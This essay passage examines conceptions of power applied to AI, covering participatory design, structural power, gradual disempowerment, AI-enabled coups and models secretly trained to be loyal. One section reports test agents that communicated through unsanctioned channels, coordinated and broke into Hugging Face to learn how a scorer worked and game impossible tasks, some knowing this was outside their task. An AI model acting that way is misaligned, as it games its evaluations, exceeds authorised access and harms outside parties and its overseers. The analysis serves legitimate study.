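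Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited 1,002 US adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, one almost twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

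score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The organisers kept statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would have the support of roughly 80% of all participants, but it would score only 0.475 and fail. With 86% support in each group, it would score 0.74 and pass. This scoring rule partly answers *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, but it protects only people whose opinions cluster together. A statement that 90% of each group accepts scores 0.81 and passes, even if the other 10% are the people it would hurt.

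About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The team then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model's answers to political questions were slightly less similar to those of Americans in every political group, probably because its principles about impartiality made it decline to answer more often.

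These differences are modest and came from a single pair of models. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. A less biased model also doesn't mean that the public gained power, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles. Participants had no say in whether to build the chatbot, who could use it, or what Anthropic did with the results. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the trial, says the team probably could not have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers, so another group could not easily have done the same without the company.

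Arnstein would probably have called this consultation, though people's votes shaped the result more directly than usual. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since tried something similar, surveying over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the document and that OpenAI made some changes where they did not. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism, which is fair, since OpenAI decides what to do with the feedback.

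Smaller groups can discuss matters in more depth. Schneiders, Arcanjo and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 where members of the public built rough models of future AI agents. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) reports difficulty in keeping people involved, finding a language shared by experts and lay people, and turning imaginative ideas into buildable systems. The European Commission had about 150 randomly chosen citizens from all 27 member states spend three months discussing democracy, including questions about AI. They made 23 recommendations, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, but the Commission does not have to follow them. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for such assemblies to become central to international AI governance.

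Because real discussions are slow and expensive, some researchers use AI models to stand in for participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated discussions with a real one in which researchers had polled the public. It finds that a simulation can look like a discussion, or match the population's opinions, without its agents changing their minds in response to one another as people do. Even a perfect simulation would give nobody more power, because a simulated parent might accurately predict real parents' objections but can't sue an agency or walk out of a meeting.

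### Can participation make things worse?

Arnstein worried that empty participation lets officials claim they have considered all sides. Companies and governments have reasons to want that. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues sincerely for giving the public a larger role, but one benefit he expects is that it will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". An organisation that mainly wants adoption could get it from a well-publicised survey that changes nothing. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers aren't really listening to what citizens tell them about AI, and suggests using AI to analyse large numbers of comments. This would help officials who receive more comments than they can read, but it wouldn't make them reconsider a decision they had already made.

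Several of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that a little participation is better than none. This is true when it works as it did in Denver, but not when the consultation uses up people's time or persuades a regulator that no stronger protection is needed. One safeguard is for the organisers to announce beforehand which decisions are still open, so that people can decline to take part if nothing they say would change the plan, and to explain publicly afterwards why they rejected any proposal.

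Participants may also be unrepresentative. A government study of Model Cities found that participants mostly came from the upwardly mobile working class, so they were unlikely to speak for the unemployed or the young. The trial with Anthropic screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had submitted confused statements in pilot tests. The organisers also could not balance the sample by race using the recruiting company's tools.

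Random selection removes some of this bias but is a poor way to find a small group. The Dutch recovery agency has recognised roughly 42,000 parents as victims, about 0.3% of the country's adults, so a random sample of 1,000 adults would include about three of them. Design justice practitioners therefore seek out the people a system is likely to harm, and worry less about whether they represent the population. Those people will still disagree among themselves, as Arnstein admitted about the poor communities she wrote about. It helps if participants answer to a wider organisation and receive some payment, as residents' leaders in Philadelphia did, at $7 a meeting.

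A deeper objection is that the phrase "shift power" leaves open who should gain power and how much. A neighbourhood group could use cameras and face recognition to drive out teenagers it dislikes. This would shift power from the police to the community, but it could still be wrong. Arnstein took seriously warnings that community control could divide public services, cost more, and let local opportunists exploit the poor as others had done.

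Supporters of design justice hold that power should move towards people whom existing hierarchies put at a disadvantage. In the neighbourhood example, this means asking the teenagers too. Supporters say less about how far power should move. Kalluri's list suggests a minimum, since people who can investigate a system, contest it and get it shut down if it is harmful are no longer powerless against it. But parents who could veto every fraud check might protect some actual fraudsters at other taxpayers' expense. Deciding how far power should move requires a view about what each side is entitled to, and measuring a shift in power does not provide one.

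### A plot with no workshop

People who plan to use AI to seize a state will not invite the public to comment on its design. If an engineer has secretly trained a model to be loyal to him, a panel of 1,000 citizens discussing how the model should behave will not know. The panel could write a principle that forbids the model to help anyone overthrow a government, but somebody would still have to check whether the model obeyed. The same problems arise with an AI system that seeks power for itself.

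Choosing representative participants would be easier than in the Dutch case, because a coup would affect nearly everyone and a random sample would be enough. Getting them to organise would be harder, because a coup that may never happen has no victims to form an association, whereas the residents of New Haven were angry about something happening on their own streets.

Design justice is more useful earlier, when governments openly decide which AI systems to buy and who will control them. For every system that an army or police force wants, legislators could ask who could refuse an unlawful order and who could switch the system off. If the answer to both is the president, they should not approve it. Citizens can't search a model for hidden loyalties themselves, but a parliament could hire auditors who answer to it, just as the residents of New Haven hired experts who answered to them to help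 draw up their plans. Engineers inside AI companies may be the only people able to notice a plot, so they need a safe way to report it.

"Power with" can also stop a coup, as it did in 1920 when a general strike helped defeat Wolfgang Kapp. The strike worked because Kapp needed the strikers' labor. Preserving this protection is a reason to keep people in some of the jobs a government depends on, even where machines would be cheaper.

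The Design Justice Network's promise to share design knowledge and tools with communities is harder to apply here. If a company publishes its model, outsiders can look for secret loyalties, but would-be plotters can also use the model's capabilities. A company could instead give several independent groups enough access to inspect the model without letting them copy it, though the public would then have to trust those groups.

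## Must someone hold the power? Agents, structures and AI systems

When we ask who gains power from an AI system, we assume that somebody holds that power. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks people can be subject to power that nobody holds, and Steven Lukes disagrees. The title of their paper, *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2008), comes from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to bulldoze his house. The driver answers that another driver would replace him, and that his orders came from the bank, which gets its own orders from the East.

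### Blame and housing

Their main example is housing in older American cities, where poor and Black residents struggle to find decent homes. For Lukes, a landlord who turns away Black tenants has power over them. So does an official who could change the zoning rules, even if he has never thought of doing so. Many White families also made things worse by moving to the suburbs, which reduced the cities' tax revenue. Lukes doesn't call that power, because nobody controlled the result. He thinks we look for the powerful partly to find out who should be held responsible for what happened.

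Hayward agrees that the landlord is to blame and that the suburban family is not, but she doesn't think power depends on blame. She asks whether a limit on people's freedom is significant, unequal, made by people and possible to change. Until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American homes, and less than 2% of them went to African Americans. Its officials had power in Lukes's sense. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but White families wanted to protect the value of their homes, often through zoning rules that kept cheaper housing out. On Hayward's view, the power had outlasted the officials. A fraud model built from old investigations can preserve the choices of retired officials in the same way.

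The philosopher Iris Marion Young called this kind of harm structural injustice. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy finds another flat she can afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. Nobody has broken the law or treated her badly, yet she may become homeless. Young thinks everyone whose ordinary actions sustain such a housing market shares a political responsibility to help change it, even though none of them is at fault.

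Sally Haslanger's *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016) helps explain why replacing individuals may not solve a problem. She borrows the example of a teacher who decides in advance to give exactly one A. Mary's excellent essay explains why she got the A and her classmates didn't, but not why only one student could get it. Similarly, if a benefits office has to recover €10 million a year, kinder caseworkers might change which families suffer without changing how many do.

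Lukes accepts that structures like these need changing, but doesn't see why changing them requires calling them power. He says agents have "two-way powers", meaning that someone has power only if she could have acted otherwise. He also worries that officials will blame the system to protect themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But a Michigan sheriff sent help even though his governor had asked him to wait for formal requests.

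Hayward answers that Lukes's view also offers an excuse. If only identifiable agents have power, residents of a rich suburb can say that nobody did anything wrong and so nothing needs to change. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) proposes judging power relations by how far the people they affect can help reshape them.

Much of this disagreement is about a word, since both sides accept that people can be responsible for fixing what they did not cause. Keith Dowding argues in *Agency and structure* (2008) that agent-based and structural accounts can describe the same world without contradiction, and that the choice between them reflects whom the speaker wants to hold responsible. But Bates argues in *Re-structuring Power* (2010) that some cases fit neither framework. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, but he accepts in *A Conversation on Power and Republicanism*, written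 with Haugaard, that unintended structural effects matter morally.

Lazar concedes that "power" is a natural word for what structures do, but reserves it for agents because other concepts can describe structural effects. "Unequal opportunity" can describe Sandy's position, but it could also describe that of someone whose town has flooded. Hayward wants a word specifically for limits that people have made and could remove.

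### Can an AI system hold power?

Foucault would reject the question, since he denied that anyone owns power. Lazar thinks some AI systems already hold it. Roughly, he says a system very likely has power over someone if:

- it can substantially affect that person;
- it could do otherwise;
- no other agent effectively controls it.

An AI system need not be conscious or morally responsible to have power. If another agent controls it, that agent has the power and the system is only a tool.

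A fixed risk score is a tool, even though a family can lose its income because of it, because the same file always produces the same number and the agency decides what to do with people who score highly. The Dutch tax authority's model was partly self-learning, but officials could still switch it off. Their control would be more doubtful if they had stopped checking the model and no longer knew how to run the office without it.

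A chatbot is harder to classify. It can affect people, for instance by persuading someone not to appeal against a benefits decision, but whether it could do otherwise depends on how we define that ability. One sign of it is that the chatbot's advice changes for a relevant reason, such as being told that the deadline for appeals is tomorrow. This is a better sign than the fact that many chatbots choose their words partly at random, since the roll of a die is also random and nobody thinks a die has power.

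Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. Their developers can retrain them or switch them off, but that doesn't seem to rule out the systems having power too. A hospital can dismiss a doctor, yet she still has power over her patients because the hospital doesn't decide what she tells each of them. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the developer's staff read 10,000 of them. The developer controls how the chatbot generally behaves, but its staff don't see the other 99.99% of conversations. It seems reasonable to say that both the developer and the chatbot have some power over the user, which means treating effective control as a matter of degree.

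### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

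The agents substantially affected another company. Some evidence also suggests that they could have done otherwise. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and others recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task but joined anyway. The 500 or so agents that used the message board but didn't join are weaker evidence, since some may have stopped running before the attack began.

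OpenAI had poor control over its agents. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. Redwood Research adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time, and the activity did wind down after many runs stopped, but the ability to stop agents gives a company little control over an attack it has not noticed.

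By Lazar's conditions, the agents probably had power over Hugging Face for a few days, and they may have held it as a group. Lazar distinguishes a group, which has some internal structure, from a collection of individuals, such as Facebook users. METR found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and that others risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, which launched the agents. Lukes points out that an office can make someone responsible even for a problem they didn't cause.

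The conditions describe what a system can do, whatever its aims. A child who inherits a newspaper has power over its journalists without having sought it. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass exercises they could not solve. Stealing the answers seemed to be a lesser aim.

Gaining access to someone else's computers in order to pass a test is power-seeking in a limited sense, and it resembles the instrumental behaviour described in the formal results on power-seeking. But knowing how one scorer works is useful only for that test, whereas money or computing power would help with almost any goal. It would be stronger evidence of power-seeking if agents gathered access they didn't need for the test, kept it afterwards or resisted shutdown. METR's investigation cannot rule out such behaviour, because it did not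 cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts.

### Losing control with nobody taking it

People could also lose power without any person or AI system seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need people. People control them explicitly by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but being needed also gives people influence. Even a selfish government has reason to educate people and keep them healthy if it needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

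AI could weaken it in stages:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and easier to copy. Those that hold back lose business, and governments that hold back fall behind their rivals.
2. Pay for work, now about 60% of American GDP, shrinks, so people have less influence as consumers.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI and less from people's work.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and culture in favour of more automation.
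5. People who want to reverse the process find that they have little left to bargain with.

Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 of revenue from people's work. If a tenth of the workforce walks out, the government loses £8. If work brings in only £10 and AI companies supply the rest, the same walkout costs £1, and ministers can more easily ignore it.

Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that killed its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems produced and spread would not need living believers. People might end up well off but with little influence. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. Taxing AI and sharing out the money would help people pay their bills, but it would also make them rely on a state that no longer needed them.

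The closest parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or other natural resources. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it while they still have an incentive to. The paper overstates the parallel by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little political power, an arrangement closer to the comfortable version of disempowerment.

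*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. Its experience is encouraging evidence of the strength of established institutions, but weaker evidence of what would happen if almost all human work lost its value.

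### Would everyone lose, and would nobody resist?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, he points out that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned the AI. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few owners, executives and officials, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users don't share. The people running a few leading companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

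A defender of the theory could answer that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. The British government acts in the King's name, but the King doesn't set its policy. However, Parliament's supporters beheaded one English king and drove out another, so the kings' loss of power looks more like a struggle between agents than a quiet drift.

Davidson accepts much of the mechanism. He finds it plausible that most people could lose power through markets and competition without any elite trying to seize it. He also describes how everyone could lose: competing companies sell AI that flatters its users, and people come to believe that handing over control is fine. He finds this more convincing than he expected, though still less worrying than a coup or a takeover. Because the process would be slow, he thinks people could study and respond to it as it happened.

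Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the writers who struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, because their institutions differ. This is a good reason to doubt a single worldwide slide into disempowerment. But the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer, in part, that strikes and protests lose their force as institutions need people less. If they are right, resistance would have to succeed while human work still mattered, and waiting to see what happens, as Davidson suggests, could mean acting too late.

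### Evidence for each view

Investigators can test the two views by asking whether the outcome depends more on who is in charge or on the rules and incentives those people work under.

| Case | Favours the agential view | Favours the structural view |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits scandal | Officials with the same rules and budgets treated families very differently | The gap between groups persisted after new officials took over |
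| AI-enabled coup | The plot would have collapsed without one particular leader | Anyone in the same office could have done it, because nobody was left who could refuse |
| Hugging Face attack | The attack depended on the choices of a few agents | Different models repeatedly behave this way when they face impossible tasks and can communicate |
| Gradual disempowerment | People keep more influence in countries whose leaders choose to protect it | Countries with very different leaders all drift the same way |

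A single case can provide both kinds of evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent did much of the organising. But OpenAI's agents had already used unsanctioned message boards for weeks, which suggests that removing that one agent would not have solved the problem.

The parliamentary committee on the Dutch scandal blamed most of the state, which favours the structural view. But in 2019 the highest administrative court dropped the harsh repayment rule without waiting for parliament to change the law. If the judges could read the law more leniently then, they could probably have done so years earlier, and so in Lukes's terms they had power over the affected families all along.

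## Which conception covers both test cases?

Deciding whether somebody must hold power is only part of what people need from a conception of it. Someone who investigates the Dutch benefits scandal, or who tries to prevent an AI-enabled seizure of power, could reasonably put five tests to each conception:

- Does it identify who or what has power?
- Does it detect power that nobody has used?
- Does it detect harm that nobody intended?
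- Does it say when power is wrong?
- Can it guide measurement or policy?

In each cell below, the first score is for the Dutch scandal and the second is for a seizure of power by coup or AI takeover.

| Conception | Who has power | Unused power | Unintended harm | When it is wrong | Measurement or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's decisional power | Yes / Partly | Partly / Partly | Partly / Partly | No / No | Yes / Partly |
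| Capacity definition in AI safety | No / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / No | Partly / Partly |
| Lukes's three faces | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Partly | Partly / Partly | Partly / Partly |
| Weber's authority | Yes / Partly | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Foucault's diffuse power | No / No | No / No | Yes / Partly | Partly / Partly | Partly / Partly |
| Matrix of domination | Partly / No | Partly / No | Yes / Partly | Yes / Partly | Yes / Partly |
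| Republican non-domination | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Partly / Partly | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Design justice | Yes / Partly | Partly / Partly | Yes / Partly | Partly / Partly | Yes / Partly |

Supporters of each theory could dispute some of these scores:

- **Dahl on unused power.** His formula covers acts that nobody has performed yet, but his New Haven method needs decisions that people have already made.
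- **Dahl on unintended harm.** His measure ignores intentions, but it also ignores a loss of income that does not change what the family does.
- **The capacity definition on who has power.** It can pick out an AI system with alarming abilities, but it does not record who took away a family's options.
- **Lukes on unintended harm.** Dutch officials had warnings and could have known better, while the developers of an AI system that seized power might have had no way of finding out.
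- **Weber on who has power.** He can trace a chain of command, but an AI system that took people's food would not need anyone to obey it.
- **Weber on unintended harm.** His definitions concern will and commands, so they miss a bias that nobody ordered.
- **Foucault on unused power.** The philosopher Miranda Fricker objects that a traffic warden's power keeps drivers off the double yellow lines even when she is issuing no tickets, though Foucault could answer that watching is already an exercise of power.
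- **The matrix of domination on when power is wrong.** It condemns hierarchies among human groups, so it has less to say about a takeover that ruined every group alike.
- **Non-domination on unintended harm.** It covers the tax authority's unchecked power, but not an accidental bias in the authority's model.
- **Non-domination on when power is wrong.** Lazar would give it a lower score, because he does not think we should try to eliminate all domination.
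- **Design justice on unused power.** It asks who could veto a system, but that is little help against a plot nobody knows about.

No conception passes every test in both cases. Non-domination does best overall, but it is weak on unintended harm, which matters a great deal in cases of algorithmic discrimination.

### Three attempts to join the cases

Some people who want AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together argue that the two groups already have a common opponent. They say that a few AI companies can make decisions that affect much of humanity without any real oversight, and that this power is the source of both biased software and the risk of catastrophe. On this view, the same companies are taking the risks whether today's AI is a crude imitator of text or close to superintelligence, so both groups should want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny. Supporters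 say that small coalitions have already delayed solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for at least a decade.

This argument is too narrow to account for both cases, though it is sensible political advice, since people can support the same law for different reasons. The Dutch risk model dates from 2013 and drew on the tax authority's own records, so slowing down the leading AI companies would not have helped the families. A president who staged an AI-enabled coup might not work for an AI company either. Supporters could widen the argument from AI companies to anyone with unaccountable power, but then it would be very close to Pettit's.

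Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) joins the cases differently. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance systems profile people in discriminatory ways. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer know what to believe, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

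Small harms could add up. In an invented example, recovery from a blackout depends on five institutions, including hospitals and banks, and each independently has a 99% chance of holding up. The chance that all five hold up is about 95%. If AI reduces each institution's chance to 90%, the chance for all five falls to about 59%, although no single decline looks catastrophic. Kasirzadeh also expects failures to spread, so the collapse of one institution would endanger the others.

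One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can spread, but most countries' institutions survived it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test the idea further with computer simulations.

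This account links the two cases through resilience, which can fall without anyone gaining power. That helps explain how discrimination could contribute to a catastrophe, but it misses much of what is wrong in each case. A parent whom officials falsely accuse of fraud has a legitimate complaint even if her country could survive any shock. A dictatorship that had replaced its soldiers with obedient machines might be extremely resilient, and that resilience would be one of the worst things about it.

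*The Digital Gorilla* keeps power as the common term but divides it into five kinds:

- Economic power is the ability to allocate or withhold money, work and other resources.
- Epistemic power is control over data and over what people accept as fact.
- Narrative power is the ability to shape how people interpret those facts.
- Authoritative power depends on people accepting that whoever gives the orders has the right to do so.
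- Physical power works through force or control over movement and space.

The kinds of power described in *The Digital Gorilla* cover both cases. The Dutch authority had economic power over the families it paid and authoritative power to demand money back. The risk score added epistemic power, because officials treated it as information about a family. A coup leader would need physical power and could use narrative power to get the public to accept the result. *The Digital Gorilla* predicts that epistemic power will strengthen the other kinds. This is plausible, since a list of likely protesters, for example, would make a dictator's police more effective.

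However, almost any harm would fit one of these five categories, and they provide no common unit for comparing a lost benefit with a lost vote. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes judging whole societies by their stability and "aspiration", meaning people's freedom and opportunity to pursue worthwhile aims. Its suggested indicators include market concentration and how often people start companies, neither of which would have revealed the Dutch scandal. Public trust, another indicator, might have fallen, but probably only after the scandal became known.

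*The Digital Gorilla* also sets a generous test for treating an AI system as an actor. The test requires that others adapt to the system, treat its outputs as decisions and find it hard to bypass. A fixed fraud score could pass, although Lazar would call it a tool of the agency that uses it. *The Digital Gorilla* accepts that calling AI an actor does not settle who is accountable for the harm it causes, but officials might still use the label to blame the software.

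### Several concepts or one disputed concept?

Pluralists doubt that the cases need a single conception. They often distinguish four views of power, each of which draws attention to something different:

| View | What counts as power | In the Dutch scandal | In a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A capacity, whether or not anyone uses it | The authority can stop a family's payments | A president commands a robot army but has not yet given an order |
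| Episodic | One party's use of power over another | An official stops the payments | The robots surround parliament |
| Systemic | Laws, norms and institutions that give power to some people and not others | The repayment rule leaves poorer families with larger debts | Procurement rules let one office control every military AI system |
| Constitutive | The shaping of people's beliefs, wants and sense of themselves | A parent begins to think she must have done something wrong | Citizens learn to see parliament as useless |

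Pluralists can also use these views to find a common purpose in AI ethics guidelines. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of guidelines and found transparency in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68. On the pluralist reading, transparency increases what people can find out and do, while fairness protects them from institutions that treat their group badly. This reading could help lawyers, engineers and philosophers talk to one another. But good things are easy to redescribe as power, since even a meal increases what somebody can do, and that is a reason to be suspicious of the reading.

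The political theorist Mark Haugaard defends pluralism in *Power: A 'Family Resemblance' Concept* (2010). He borrows the idea of family resemblance from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common but overlap in various ways, as relatives may share a nose or a walk. Haugaard thinks power is similar, a family of concepts that includes "power to", "power over", empowerment and legitimate power. He does not accept every use of the word, because a concept has to be useful for some purpose.

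Lukes had called power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people will always argue about its proper use because their answers depend partly on their values. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, saw no sign that these arguments would end soon. Haugaard thinks Lukes was moving in the right direction but stopped short of accepting several concepts of power.

The lawyer and the sociologist disagreed about where the power lay in the fraud-score case. For Haugaard, their definitions could serve different purposes, and both people could be right. If the concept of power is instead essentially contested, the definitions compete, and each person is defending a view about what matters and who should be held responsible.

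Lukes seems to have moved closer to Haugaard. The philosopher Robert Vinten reports in *Power – A Surveyable Representation* (2025) that Lukes has since suggested that different uses of language have different concepts of power, so the search for a single one is illusory. Vinten agrees that there are several concepts but warns against inventing a new one for every setting. If one person reports that a president has no legal power to ignore a court, and another wonders whether that is true, they mean the same thing by "power". Someone who says the president does have the power, because he ignored a court last month and nobody stopped him, means something else.

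Haugaard is probably right that the lawyer and the sociologist could stop arguing about the word "power". But if the agency could afford only one remedy, an appeals office or a rebuilt set of records, the two would still disagree about which to choose, and two useful concepts would not settle it. Lukes's original view better explains why such arguments continue after everyone has defined their terms.

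### Widen non-domination or combine several conceptions?

Non-domination does well on most of the tests, so one way to cover both cases is to widen it. Pettit asks whether people control an agent's capacity to interfere with them. The wider test could be whether they can contest and change any serious limit that human beings have created, including one that no particular person maintains. This borrows Hayward's standard for judging power relations. The citizenship factor and the repayment rule would both count under this test, whatever the developers and lawmakers intended. So would a robot army loyal to one person, or an economy in which people had gradually lost their influence.

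The wider version is less precise. Hardly anyone can change the price of housing or the language they grew up with, so defenders of the wider version would have to say which limits are serious and how much influence is enough. Pettit's version usually identifies someone who should give up power or accept a check on it, while the wider one may identify only a practice.

Having a say does not guarantee fair treatment either. Suppose people without Dutch citizenship had full voting rights and made up 5% of the electorate. The other 95% could still outvote them and keep the citizenship factor. Pettit's tough-luck test is meant to detect a hostile will, but the majority might not care what happened to non-citizens, and indifference is harder to recognise than hostility. The wider version would probably need a separate principle against discrimination.

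The alternative is to keep several conceptions and use each to answer a different question. In the Dutch scandal, an investigator could start with an intersectional audit to find out which families suffered most. She could then use Dahl's comparison to identify whose decisions would have changed the result, and Lukes's questions to learn why the complaints stayed hidden for so long. Finally, she could use Pettit's question to examine whether the authority could do the same thing again. In the coup case, she would have to begin with Pettit's question, because there would be no victims or decisions to study yet.

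This approach takes more work, and its parts can conflict. Suppose an agency replaces its caseworkers with software that a court supervises closely. The share of honest claimants it investigates falls from 6% to 2% among citizens, and from 8% to 5% among non-citizens. A republican could welcome the change because everyone now has a better check on the agency. But non-citizens used to be 1.3 times as likely as citizens to face a needless investigation, and are now 2.5 times as likely. Someone using the matrix of domination would want to know why non-citizens gained less. The agency would still have to decide how much the gap matters.

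An investigator who uses several conceptions of power could also pick whichever one supports the conclusion she already favours. She can guard against this by stating beforehand which question she will use each conception to answer and what evidence would change her mind.

The combination seems better for harm that has already happened, because any single question would miss too much. The republican question has an advantage in prevention because it is quicker to answer. Legislators who must vote on a military AI contract next week have time to ask who could stop the system, but probably not to hold several inquiries.

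### The case against using power as the common variable

Both candidates assume that power is the right thing to look for. A sceptic could object that a concept broad enough to cover both a benefits form and the end of civilisation explains very little. Parietti argues in *On the Concept of Power* that most definitions of power reduce to a tautology, in which someone has power if they can do something, and "can" just means having the power to do it. If so, saying that a company got its way because it was powerful may mean only that it got its way because it could.

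More specific claims avoid this problem. For example, someone might claim that the Dutch authority could ignore parents' letters because the courts kept upholding its decisions. This implies that the authority would have answered more letters if the courts had ruled differently, and an investigator could look for evidence of that. By contrast, the claim that "power relations caused the scandal" rules out almost nothing. Parietti's objection therefore applies to many vague claims about AI and power, but not to claims about who could do what, and why.

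Some discrimination is also better described as unfair distribution. The American health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs gave them too small a share of extra care. If the patients had elected the managers who chose the algorithm, they would have had more power over the decision, but sick people would still have missed out on care. If a speech recognition app misunderstands one regional accent twice as often as others, people with that accent get a worse product, even though nobody is ruling them.

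Defenders of the power-based account can reply that power explains why unfair shares arise and last. The patients could not see how the algorithm worked, so they could hardly object to it. Power often does explain this, and it is worth investigating, but what caused an injustice is a separate question from what makes it unjust. A hospital could correct the shares without giving patients any more say.

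The sceptic's other example is an AI system that destroys people without ruling them. Kasirzadeh recalls a thought experiment, attributed to Marvin Minsky, in which an advanced AI system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The system has no malice towards anyone and, as Bales noted of very capable systems, may have no use for power over people. If everyone starved as a result, it would be odd to object mainly that the system lacked legitimate authority.

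A republican could reply that people were at the machine's mercy before it took anything, so their loss of control would have been an earlier warning than the food shortage. This is a good reason to watch who controls such systems. It is a less convincing explanation of why the outcome would be so bad, since most people would think human extinction terrible even if an asteroid caused it. Power may therefore be a useful warning sign in both cases without being the main thing wrong in either.

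### One frontier project or several?

The choice of conception matters in practice when governments consider whether to concentrate frontier AI (the most capable systems) in a single supervised project. With no rivals to overtake it, the project could stop for safety tests. But whoever controlled it would have systems that nobody else could match.

Suppose experts agreed on these invented figures for the next ten years:

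| Arrangement | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of AI-enabled coup | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised project | 1% | 3% | About 4% |
| Five competing developers | 6% | 1% | About 7% |

Someone who thinks a coup and a takeover are equally bad and wants to make both as unlikely as possible should choose the single project. A researcher who uses the capacity definition and worries mostly about AI systems gaining power would prefer it even more strongly.

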